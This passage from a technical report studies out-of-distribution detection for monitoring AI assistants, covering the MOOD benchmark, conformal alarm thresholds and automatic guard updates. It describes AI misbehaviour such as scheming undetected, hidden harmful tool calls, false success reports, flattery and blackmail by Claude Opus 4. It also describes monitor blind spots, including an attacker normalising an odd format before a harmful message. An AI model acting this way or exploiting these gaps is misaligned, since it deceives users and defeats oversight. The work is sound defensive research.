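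The to-do assistant allows a similar design. A simulated tool can return successes, timeouts, permission errors and malformed replies, and record each result. A program can then check the assistant's report against the record, so researchers can test thousands of unfamiliar cases without human graders.

### A validation procedure

A developer can combine these lessons into a test of any OOD score:

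1. Fix the configuration, including $k$, on development groups, and check that no unfamiliar test group is also in the reference set.
2. Collect familiar inputs and several types of unfamiliar input, such as new tools, new languages and new kinds of failure. Grade the model's replies without looking at the scores.
3. Sort the inputs into ten equal bins by score and plot the error rate in each with a confidence interval. With 169 inputs per bin, as in the vulnerability study, the interval is up to 7.5 percentage points either side.
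4. Compute the AUROC for ranking wrong replies above correct ones, and the share of wrong replies the score catches when it flags 1% of the correct ones. Bins can show a steep trend even when both are poor.
5. Compute the same figures for the model's confidence on the same inputs. Then fit a simple error predictor to the development data, once with confidence alone and once with confidence and distance, and compare the two on the final test.
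6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 within each type of shift and within the familiar inputs.

The step 1 check for leftover examples can reverse a result. Balachandran found a document classifier for which an OOD detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, had been in the training data and were still in the reference set. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 0.911. A warning sign of such a leak is that a classifier trained with labels separates the groups almost perfectly while every distance score stays below 0.65. In controlled tests with known leaks, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated cases and 1 of 32 clean ones.

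Step 6 matters because a score can appear to predict errors when it only reflects which group an input belongs to. Suppose the assistant errs on 10 of 100 familiar requests and 40 of 100 requests that involve a new tool. A score that ranks every new-tool request above every familiar one, but is random within each group, has an AUROC of 0.70 for errors overall and 0.50 within each group. The developer could use this score to learn that new-tool requests need attention, but a list of known tools would also show that. The score can't identify which 40 of the new-tool requests will go wrong.

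## Flagging conversations that safety training did not cover

To test an OOD score on safety failures, researchers need failures that they know the training data lacks. Such failures are hard to identify for production models, which companies train on large safety datasets that outsiders can't inspect. Once someone publishes a new kind of failure, developers are also likely to train the next generation of models to avoid it. Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by training their own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests those monitors on seven kinds of failure that the dataset leaves out.

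### Restricted training data and held-out failures

The guard models learn from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To create them, Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model reply with a specified level of harmful intent, and used another model to score how harmful each reply was. Of the seven held-out kinds of failure, four involve unusual prompts, and three (scheming, flattery and controlling replies) pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies.

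| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Test conversations | Apparent matches in guard training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with an adversarial request | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool or reports success after a failed call | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool use | Makes harmful tool calls without telling the user | 1,488 | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.6% |
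| Scheming | Reasons about pursuing a harmful aim undetected | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme flattery | Praises the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling replies | Subtly steers users towards harming themselves | 1,499 | 7.8% |

The last column comes from a leakage audit, in which Feng and colleagues described each failure to a language model and asked it whether sampled conversations matched the description. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched. Some training conversations matched too, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judging model. They also checked that the test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a detector can't separate them by those properties alone.

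Controlling replies may not be very far outside the training data. Their 7.8% amounts to about 6,600 training conversations if the audited sample was representative, and the guard models catch them more often than any other held-out failure.

### Combining a guard model with an OOD score

Guard scores and Mahalanobis distances have different scales. Typical distances in MOOD range from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore add them with a weight $\lambda$:

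$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires no examples of the held-out failures.

In the toy example below, suppose that the alarm threshold has to equal the score of one odd but harmless conversation.

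| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined, $\lambda = 0$ | Combined, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Combined, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but harmless | −4 | 80 | −4 | 4 | 76 |
| Familiar harmful request | 5 | 65 | 5 | 11.5 | 70 |
| False report after a failed tool call | −5 | 95 | −5 | 4.5 | 90 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the monitor is just the guard model and misses the false report. With $\lambda = 1$, distance dominates, so the monitor catches the false report but misses the familiar harmful request. The rule therefore excludes this value. A weight of 0.1 catches both, and the rule would allow any weight below 0.6.

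### Recall on each kind of failure

The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis distance | Guard + Mahalanobis distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
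| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version catches about 91% of the time. Over the seven held-out failures alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% when Mahalanobis distance is added, and 39.2% when perplexity is added too.

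Almost all of the improvement comes from jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and controlling replies. Mahalanobis distance triples recall on hidden tool use, but the monitor still misses more than 90% of cases. On insecure code, recall rises from zero to about 1.8% (36 of 1,998 conversations). Adding perplexity gives the best average but undoes most of the gains in these two categories. The combined monitor flags 0.7% of hidden tool use and 0.6% of insecure code, slightly less than it would catch by flagging conversations at random at 1%, the rate at which it flags familiar harmless conversations.

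A language model that graded each conversation against written principles had the highest recall on hidden tool use, at 14.7%. Its average recall was only 18.2%, and the same approach caught nothing with the other five base models. The grader occasionally gave harmless conversations very bad grades, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false alarms at 1%.

The benefit of Mahalanobis distance depended on which activations it used. Feng and colleagues tested activations from the pretrained model and the guard model, with three kinds of pooling for each. The guard model's last token gave the 44.8% average recall, while the other five options gave 39.3–40.6%, little better than using no distance. They made this comparison on the held-out failures, so the best option could have won by chance. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because adding the distance also raised average recall for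 all five other base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

The gain also depends on the false positive rate. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 9B, whose averages differ slightly from those above, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall by 1.2 points at a 0.5% false positive rate and by 12.2 points at 2%.

### The line from safe to unsafe

Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B. They projected the activations for 200 conversations from each test set onto the directions of greatest variation. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling replies also lay along this line, but tool deception and insecure code lay far from it.

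They report that Mahalanobis distance helps most with the failures farthest from this line, but they measure improvement relative to the guard model's own recall. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code, an infinite relative gain, and from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks, a relative gain of 69%. In percentage points, jailbreaks gained more (22.2 versus 3.2), so the plot does not explain where the monitor catches the most additional failures.

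Many of the test conversations also look familiar in the plot. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is due to feature collapse, since a guard model only has to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

### Ensembles, larger models and more varied data

Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train several models and look for disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their five scores. With Gemma 2 9B, the ensemble's average recall was 37.1%, compared with 38.8% for a single guard model. The five models gave highly correlated scores, so they tended to miss the same conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ensemble's average recall was 1.5 points higher than a single model's.

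Using a much larger guard model helped no more than adding OOD detectors to a small one, at least in the Qwen2.5 family. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with distance and perplexity scores reached an average recall of 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone reached 36.0%. The perplexity score needs a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the smaller system has about a tenth as many parameters in total as the larger one.

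The advantage was smaller in the Gemma 2 family. The 2-billion-parameter combination averaged 34.8%, compared with 38.8% for the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone. The 27-billion-parameter combination scored 40.8%, less than the 9-billion-parameter combination. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest model.

Production guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD includes, and enough variety might make OOD detection unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the failures, then tested it on the seventh. Some improvement would be expected even if variety didn't help, because the two tool-use failures resemble each other. So they also trained six separate guard models, each with one of the six added failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If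 the single model trained on all six failures does better than the six models combined, variety itself must have helped.

| Failure left out of training | Original guard model | Union of six models | One model trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
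| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single model did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool use, but not on most other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone, and the result for insecure code supports this conclusion.

The comparison puts varied data at a disadvantage, however, because each of the six models can flag a different 1% of harmless conversations, so the union may have a false positive rate of up to 6%. Training on the other six failures also raised average recall on the held-out failures from 31.3% to 51.8%, while both OOD detectors together raised it to 39.2%. Part of the increase from training comes from similarities between failures, but a developer can benefit from those too. The experiment didn't test a guard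 model with both varied training data and an OOD detector, which a developer would probably want.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

As the first section described, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding perplexity lowered this only to 97.8%. At the same threshold, distance alone caught only 2.7% of the missing-tool cases. In this guard model's activations, a change of language evidently departs much further from the training data than a false report of success does.

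Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. So few examples can have a large effect because they increase the variance along the direction that separates them from the other examples. Suppose 10,000 English examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, and every Swahili conversation lies 10 units from their mean along it. Each Swahili conversation is then 100 standard deviations from the mean. After the developer adds 20 Swahili examples, the standard deviation rises to about 0.46 and the distance falls to about 22 standard deviations.

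Someone first has to confirm that the new conversations are harmless. The 7.6% rate is also still more than seven times the rate for familiar English conversations. The added examples make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the monitor too. MOOD's Swahili set contains only harmless conversations, so it can't be used to measure how many harmful ones the monitor would then miss.

An alternative monitor combines the guard model with a language model's estimate of its own certainty that a conversation is acceptable. This monitor flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations and had an average recall of 41.2%.

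### A detector trained only on safe text

MOOD's monitors learn from both safe and unsafe examples. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues use only safe ones. As described earlier, they convert prompts to vectors with three public text encoders. For each encoder, they draw a ball around every reference prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest reference neighbour. They draw another around the new input that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other inputs under test. They then compute four numbers:

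- Precision is 1 if the input lies inside any reference prompt's ball and 0 otherwise.
- Density measures how many of those balls contain the input.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the input's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the input's own ball contains at least one reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

The three encoders produce twelve numbers for each input. A statistical model fitted to the numbers from safe prompts then scores how unusual each input's combination is.

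Recall and coverage alone gave error rates of at most 4% on four toxicity benchmarks, compared with 21–35% for precision and density alone. But recall and coverage depend on which other inputs the operator tests at the same time. As in the dataset coverage measure described earlier, the ball around an isolated input can be large enough to reach the reference data, so a single harmful prompt in ordinary traffic may be harder to detect than one in a test set full of similar prompts.

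Ganguly and colleagues define their error rates as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But their numbers fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. For example, they report rates of 22.17% and 25.17% on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful test prompts. These rates equal 133 and 151 of the 600 harmful prompts, but neither matches a whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts. The 2% reported for OffensEval, quoted earlier under the paper's definition, probably means that the detector missed 2% of the offensive tweets while flagging 5% of the safe prompts.

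AUROC doesn't have this ambiguity. It reached 0.968 on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 0.98 on 46 adversarial prompts written to look harmless. The best version scored only 0.728 on BeaverTails and 0.679 on XSTest, two other safety benchmarks. DuoGuard, a trained safety classifier, scored 0.853 and 0.842 on them.

No method did much better than chance on HH-RLHF, with preferred replies as the safe set and rejected replies as the harmful set. Ganguly and colleagues explain that many of the supposedly safe replies contain profanity and that the two kinds of reply have nearly identical vectors. They conclude that the approach works only when the vectors for safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions, which depends on choosing the safe examples carefully.

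All of these vectors come from outside encoders, so the scores can't show whether the deployed assistant's training included anything similar.

### Evidence about the assistant's own safety training

MOOD has a related limit. Feng and colleagues assembled conversations in which an assistant had already misbehaved and counted how many a monitor flagged. These counts can show that distance helps to find bad conversations, but not that an assistant behaves worse as conversations get farther from its own safety data. To test that, a study would need the assistant's activations, its safety data, and graded replies to conversations at many distances from that data. None of the studies of safety training discussed here has all three.

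The closest evidence for a production model is Anthropic's investigation of blackmail by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic initially hypothesised that its behavioural training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, that the model had generalised badly from some other part of its training, or that the safety training had gaps. The evidence for gaps, described in the first section, comes from the contents of the training data and the effects of retraining, not from a coverage score computed from the model's activations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like scenarios can suppress misbehaviour there without necessarily generalising to unfamiliar situations.

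Fine-tuning data alone may not determine how a model behaves in situations the data doesn't cover. In another experiment, Anthropic gave models an extra training stage based on different specifications of their values, then fine-tuned them on identical data about cheese preferences. The models generalised to different values in areas such as art and transportation. A coverage measure that only compared the text of new questions with the fine-tuning data would give these models the same score.

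Other work examines a model's safety data without measuring which inputs it covers. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning better when the safety data is less similar to the later data, so similarity to the safety data is not always protective. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts a model's unsafe response rate from a dataset before training on it. When Qwen3-14B was trained on a harmless dataset with no safety topics, the rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method predicted a rise to 52.1%, almost three times the actual increase. An overall rate also doesn't identify which requests are risky.

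### Training on misleading questions

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of when safety behaviour should carry over to unfamiliar wording. They train models on "cunning" questions, which invite a plausible but wrong reading. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that considers only the short distance recommends walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

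The theory describes an input by its meaning $z$ and its surface form $n$, and approximates the model's representation as

$$h = Wz + Vn.$$

If $V$ were zero, rewording a request would never change its representation. Training on questions whose surface forms vary in many ways can make $V$ small along the directions of that variation, but it doesn't constrain the other directions. With some of the paper's terms grouped together, the average change $D$ in the representation after rewording satisfies

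$$D \le \rho\,(\varepsilon \cos\alpha + L \sin\alpha).$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the change in surface form, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the directions covered in training. The term $\varepsilon$ shrinks as training error falls and grows if the training data barely varied along one of the covered directions. $L$ is the model's sensitivity to changes along directions that training did not cover.

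Suppose $\rho = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 2$. If the rewording lies entirely within the covered directions, the limit on $D$ is 0.1. At an angle of 30° to them, the limit is 1.09, and at 90° it is 2. A large limit means only that this training provides no guarantee, not that the model will fail. A second result shows that the chance of a wrong safety decision on a reworded request is at most the chance that the original decision was wrong or nearly wrong, plus a term proportional to $D$.

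Wang and colleagues tested the approach on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 72,000 cunning questions derived from posts on a Chinese forum. They also gave some versions ordinary safety training on 5,076 non-adversarial examples. They evaluated the models on three adversarial benchmarks. Training on cunning questions alone reduced the rate of unsafe or borderline replies by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Training on cunning questions and then on the safety examples made the rate 12.0 points lower than safety training alone, with a reduction for every model on every benchmark.

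The benefit was smaller with a stronger safety training method. The average rate fell from 17.40% to 15.05%, but the rate rose in two of the nine comparisons. With ordinary safety training, the models that had first seen cunning questions also refused harmless prompts 0.8 to 2 percentage points more often.

Wang and colleagues ran each training configuration only once per model, and their results don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method. The questions included 681 with safety-related content, and the study doesn't report training without those 681. The gains could therefore have causes other than the one the theory proposes.

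The paper never measures $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ or $L$, and its analysis of the models' written reasoning gives the theory little support. After safety training, the models that had seen cunning questions were no better at identifying the intent behind a disguised request (changes between −1.9 and +1.1 percentage points), but they were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. The theory is about recognising the same meaning in different wording, but the improvement came mainly from what the models did after recognising it.

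Researchers could estimate something close to $\alpha$ from activations. They could reword the safety training requests without changing their meaning, subtract each original request's representation from that of its reworded version, and keep the directions in which these differences vary substantially. The share of a new rewording's effect that falls outside those directions would measure how far it goes beyond the variation in training. To test whether this share predicts failures, they could fine-tune an assistant on a restricted safety set, as Feng and colleagues did with their monitors, and grade the assistant's own replies to requests inside and outside the covered directions.

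## Setting an alarm threshold and acting on flags

An operator can't interpret a Mahalanobis distance of 95 without knowing how often familiar, harmless conversations score that high. Scoring a sample of such conversations provides an estimate, which the operator can use to set a threshold. The operator then has to decide what to do with the conversations above it, most of which will be harmless.

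### Conformal p-values

Statisticians call the sample of familiar, safe conversations a calibration set. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard way to use it. If the $n$ calibration conversations have scores $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ and a new conversation has score $S$, its conformal p-value has the same form as the share $q$ used earlier for attribution scores, but it counts high scores instead of low ones:

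$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n + 1}.$$

The detector flags the conversation if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false alarm rate the operator will accept. If ten of 2,160 calibration conversations score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 11/2,161, or about 0.5%. A detector with $\alpha$ = 1% would flag the new conversation.

The rule works because a familiar, safe conversation is equally likely to land at any of the $n + 1$ places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%. This holds however the scores are distributed. Even a useless score gets the right false alarm rate, but it catches few bad conversations.

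The calibration conversations must be separate from those used to fit the detector, because a detector tends to give its own training data low scores. *AdaptiveGuard* sets its guard model's threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' scores, so about 1% of familiar prompts should exceed it. The reported precision and recall imply that about 33 of 954 familiar test prompts (3.5%) did. Other differences between the training and test prompts may explain part of the gap.

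The size of the calibration set limits how low an operator can set the false-alarm rate. With the 2,160 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues used to set their thresholds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,161, or about 0.05%. An operator who wants one false alarm per 10,000 safe conversations needs at least 9,999 calibration conversations, because with fewer, no score is high enough to trigger the alarm.

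Even 9,999 may be too few. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, while a real operator has only one. With 9,999 conversations and a target of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the true false alarm rate is above the target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the size needed to keep the rate below $\alpha$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

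$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the calibration set needs at least 299 conversations, and for a rate of one in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. At these minimum sizes, the threshold must be set at the highest calibration score. A larger set allows a lower threshold with the same confidence, which catches more bad conversations.

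### When traffic changes

The guarantee assumes the calibration conversations and new familiar ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If an operator calibrates the to-do assistant's detector in March and the company adds a calendar tool in June, the June conversations are not exchangeable with the March ones. Ordinary calendar requests may then trigger the alarm far more often than 1% of the time.

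Gao measured such a failure in monitors that read an agent's activations and predict whether it will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Gao set the threshold on 100 safe cases to give a false alarm rate of at most 10%. With the same model and threshold, the rate was 18.7% on 75 new cases, which involved different user tasks. If the two sets had been exchangeable, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

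One remedy is to give more weight to calibration conversations that resemble current traffic. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only where the two overlap. If no calibration conversation mentions a calendar, no weighting can show how calendar requests normally score. The weights can also fail without warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated the weights by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of four safety classifiers, the model separated the two perfectly, so every weight fell to its minimum and the correction had no effect.

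Fresh calibration data is more reliable, and an operator can monitor the stream of p-values to learn when it is needed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each conversation. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed and each p-value remains valid given all the earlier ones, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

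Real traffic can violate that condition without any lasting change, as when one server outage produces thousands of failed tool calls in an hour. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) applied monitors of this type to time series in which neighbouring observations depend on each other. Every monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs, although the theoretical limit for exchangeable data was about nine. Leong found that false alarms from a different drift monitor rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic unless it was recalibrated on representative traffic. A drift alarm is a reason to inspect recent conversations, but it doesn't prove that the detector has stopped working.

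### How many flags are real

Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations, of which 200 are bad. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, roughly the best results of Feng and colleagues, catches 90 of the bad ones. It also flags 1% of the other 999,800, which is 9,998, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations is bad.

Harmless but unfamiliar traffic makes this worse. The table adds a case in which 2% of conversations are in a language missing from the reference set, and the monitor flags 98% of those conversations. In the last row, the operator has added a few examples of the language to the reference set, which cuts the share flagged to 7.6%, as it did for Swahili.

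| Traffic | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless traffic is familiar | 90 | 9,998 | 0.9% |
| 2% is harmless but unfamiliar, and 98% of it triggers the alarm | 90 | about 29,400 | 0.3% |
| The same 2%, after adding examples | 90 | about 11,300 | 0.8% |

The 45% recall also overstates how well the monitor catches some kinds of failure, because it is an average over several kinds. If all 200 bad conversations were false reports after failed tool calls, the monitor using Mahalanobis distance would catch about five of them.

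For half of the flags to be real at 45% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000, which would also lower recall. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance had 56.3% recall at a 2% false positive rate, but 34.9% at 0.5%. Their 2,160 safe conversations are too few to measure recall at a false positive rate of one in 11,000.

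An operator can also set a target $\alpha$ for the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ conversations from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ conversations. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps this rate below $\alpha$ when used with conformal p-values. Flagging 100 of a million conversations with a target of 10% requires p-values of at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration conversations.

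A false discovery here is a flagged conversation that comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. A harmless chat in a new language counts as a true discovery, so an operator could meet the 10% target even if nearly every flagged conversation were harmless.

### Choosing a response

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the first row of the table, the alarm flags 111 harmless conversations for every bad one. Refusing every flagged conversation makes sense only if one bad reply does more harm than 111 needless refusals.

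Refusal suits services with a narrow purpose, such as a shopping assistant that receives a request for medical advice. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that rejects or reroutes such requests before the model writes anything. The gate is a linear classifier trained on a hidden layer, with its threshold set by conformal calibration. On a set of banking requests, it rejected 18.2% of valid requests when it caught 95% of those outside the permitted types. Mahalanobis distance rejected 82.6% of valid requests at the same catch rate, but unlike the classifier, it doesn't use examples of out-of-scope requests. Even 18.2% would be too many refusals for most services.

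A cautious reply inconveniences the user less. After a failed tool call, the to-do assistant could show the tool's message and say that it can't confirm the task was saved. This is useful if the alarm is right, and a false alarm is only mildly annoying. But a developer has to write a safe fallback for situations nobody anticipated. None of the studies discussed here tests whether cautious replies reduce harm.

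A stronger check, such as a larger model that compares the reply with the tool's log, can remove most false alarms before a person sees them. Suppose it keeps the flag on 90% of the bad conversations among the 10,088 flagged, and on 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 bad conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags are real. Because the check runs on only 1% of traffic, it can use more compute per conversation. Its error rate has to be measured on flagged conversations, because unfamiliar cases may be harder for the larger model too.

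Human review is the best source of reliable labels, and a reviewer can notice kinds of problems that no classifier has learned to detect. At two minutes each, reviewing all 10,088 flags would take 336 hours. Hennhöfer and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms make people trust the system less. Review usually comes too late to stop a chat reply, but an agent about to delete files or send money can wait for approval.

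Of these responses, only adding training data changes how the assistant handles the situation next time. It takes longer, and the developer has to know what the right reply would have been. The developer can use real examples from reviewed flags and add text generated to cover missing features.

An operator can combine these responses by giving each its own threshold. For example, a p-value below 1% could trigger the stronger check, and only a bad result from that check would lead to refusal or human review.

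### Updating a guard model automatically

*AdaptiveGuard*, published in September 2025, uses flags to trigger new training directly. It responds to a weakness in LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model that blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of those encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

The system has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to label prompts safe or unsafe. The researchers used 19,138 short prompts for this and another 17,176 jailbreak prompts to help the model separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.
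2. Flag a prompt if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold.
3. Update the guard model's added LoRA weights on each flagged prompt.

The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 prompts made with ten jailbreak methods, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. For each method, the researchers then updated the guard model on about 50 flagged prompts and tested it on 50 others. The guard model reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% on familiar prompts. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA lowered that score to 80%.

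The 96.8% precision depends on a test set in which more than half the prompts were attacks. With 200 attacks in a million prompts and the 3.5% false alarm rate calculated earlier, the detector would catch 191 attacks and flag about 34,600 harmless prompts. Only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct. If the system then labeled every flagged prompt unsafe and trained on those labels, nearly all of them would be wrong.

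The experiment could not reveal this problem because every prompt used for updates was a real attack, and the study included no harmless unfamiliar prompts to test for it. For example, one of the ten attack methods translates harmful requests into Zulu. A guard model could block all of these attacks by learning to block everything in Zulu, and its score on familiar English prompts would not drop. An operator who copies the design should have someone label each flagged prompt before the update and add harmless prompts in the same format.

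Transurban, a toll road operator with its own customer assistant, took part in the research, but the tests used public datasets and simulated attacks. Papers from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to include any results for coverage flags in production, although companies may use such flags without publishing about them.

### Silencing an alarm or changing the model

When the developer adds a reviewed conversation to the detector's reference set, similar conversations look familiar and no longer trigger the alarm, but the assistant behaves as before. Training the assistant on the conversation may change its behaviour, but it also changes the activations, so the developer has to recompute the reference vectors and recalibrate the threshold.

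Adding flagged conversations to the reference set is reasonable when the assistant already handles the situation well, as it might with harmless chats in a new language. But the score then no longer measures coverage by the training data, because the reference set includes conversations the model never trained on. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping reviewed conversations in a second set. The alarm would sound only for inputs far from both sets, and coverage reports would use only the training data.

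As with the Swahili examples, harmful conversations may become familiar too. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 failed tool calls that the assistant reported truthfully and adds them to the reference set. If the detector scores only the conversation before the reply, all failed calls may now look familiar, including those the assistant will later report as successes. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless messages in an odd format, then a harmful one once the format no longer triggers the alarm.

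Mistakes in the calibration set also make the detector miss bad conversations. Suppose 100 false reports slip in among 2,160 safe conversations, and all of them score higher than the safe ones. A new false report will rank somewhere among those 100, so at a 1% false alarm rate the detector will flag only about 22% of new false reports. With a clean set, it would have flagged them all.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on six image datasets. With a target false alarm rate of 1% and a calibration set in which 5% of images were unnoticed outliers, the detector caught about half as many outliers as with a clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% without checking them raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%, because it also removed unusual but legitimate images. When people labeled the 50 highest-scoring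 images and deleted only the real outliers, the detector caught about 91% as many outliers as with a clean set, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

Automatically updating a detector's reference data is risky even without an attacker. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that ranks each observation against all earlier ones. After a change, the new observations gradually fill the comparison set, and the p-values start to look normal again. A detector that adds all recent traffic to its reference data would eventually stop flagging a persistent fault for the same reason. Before accepting an addition, a developer can rerun the detector on known bad conversations of the same kind and check that recall has not dropped. If the addition is chats in a new language, for example, the test would use harmful chats in that language.

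### A checklist for judging a coverage claim

Gao proposes that any claim about an activation monitor should specify eight things, including what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations and what counts as one alarm. The questions below adapt that idea to measuring coverage.

1. **Which examples are in the reference set?** The deployed model should have trained on all of them, and reviewed additions should be listed separately.
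2. **What does the score read, and when?** The claim should name the model version, layer and tokens, and say whether the score is available before the reply.
3. **What counts as one alarm?** The false alarm rate should be stated for whole conversations or agent trajectories, because false alarms on single steps add up.
4. **How large and how recent is the calibration set?** It should be separate from the data used to fit the detector and large enough for the claimed alarm rate.
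5. **Did the false alarm rate hold on later traffic, and for each group of users?** In Gao's tests, one text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack.
6. **How many failures does it catch at the threshold in use?** One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. The failures in the test should have played no part in choosing the layer or the score.
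7. **Does it beat a simpler check?** A fair comparison gives a guard model or text classifier the same conversation at the same moment.
8. **What share of flags would be real in deployment?** This requires an estimate of how rare bad conversations are and how much harmless traffic is unfamiliar.
9. **What happens after a flag?** Someone should be responsible for reviewing flags and approving additions to the reference set, with a record of each decision.
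10. **Does the conclusion go beyond unfamiliarity?** A claim that flagged inputs are more likely to cause errors or harm needs graded replies as evidence.

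## Misbehaviour in situations the data appears to cover

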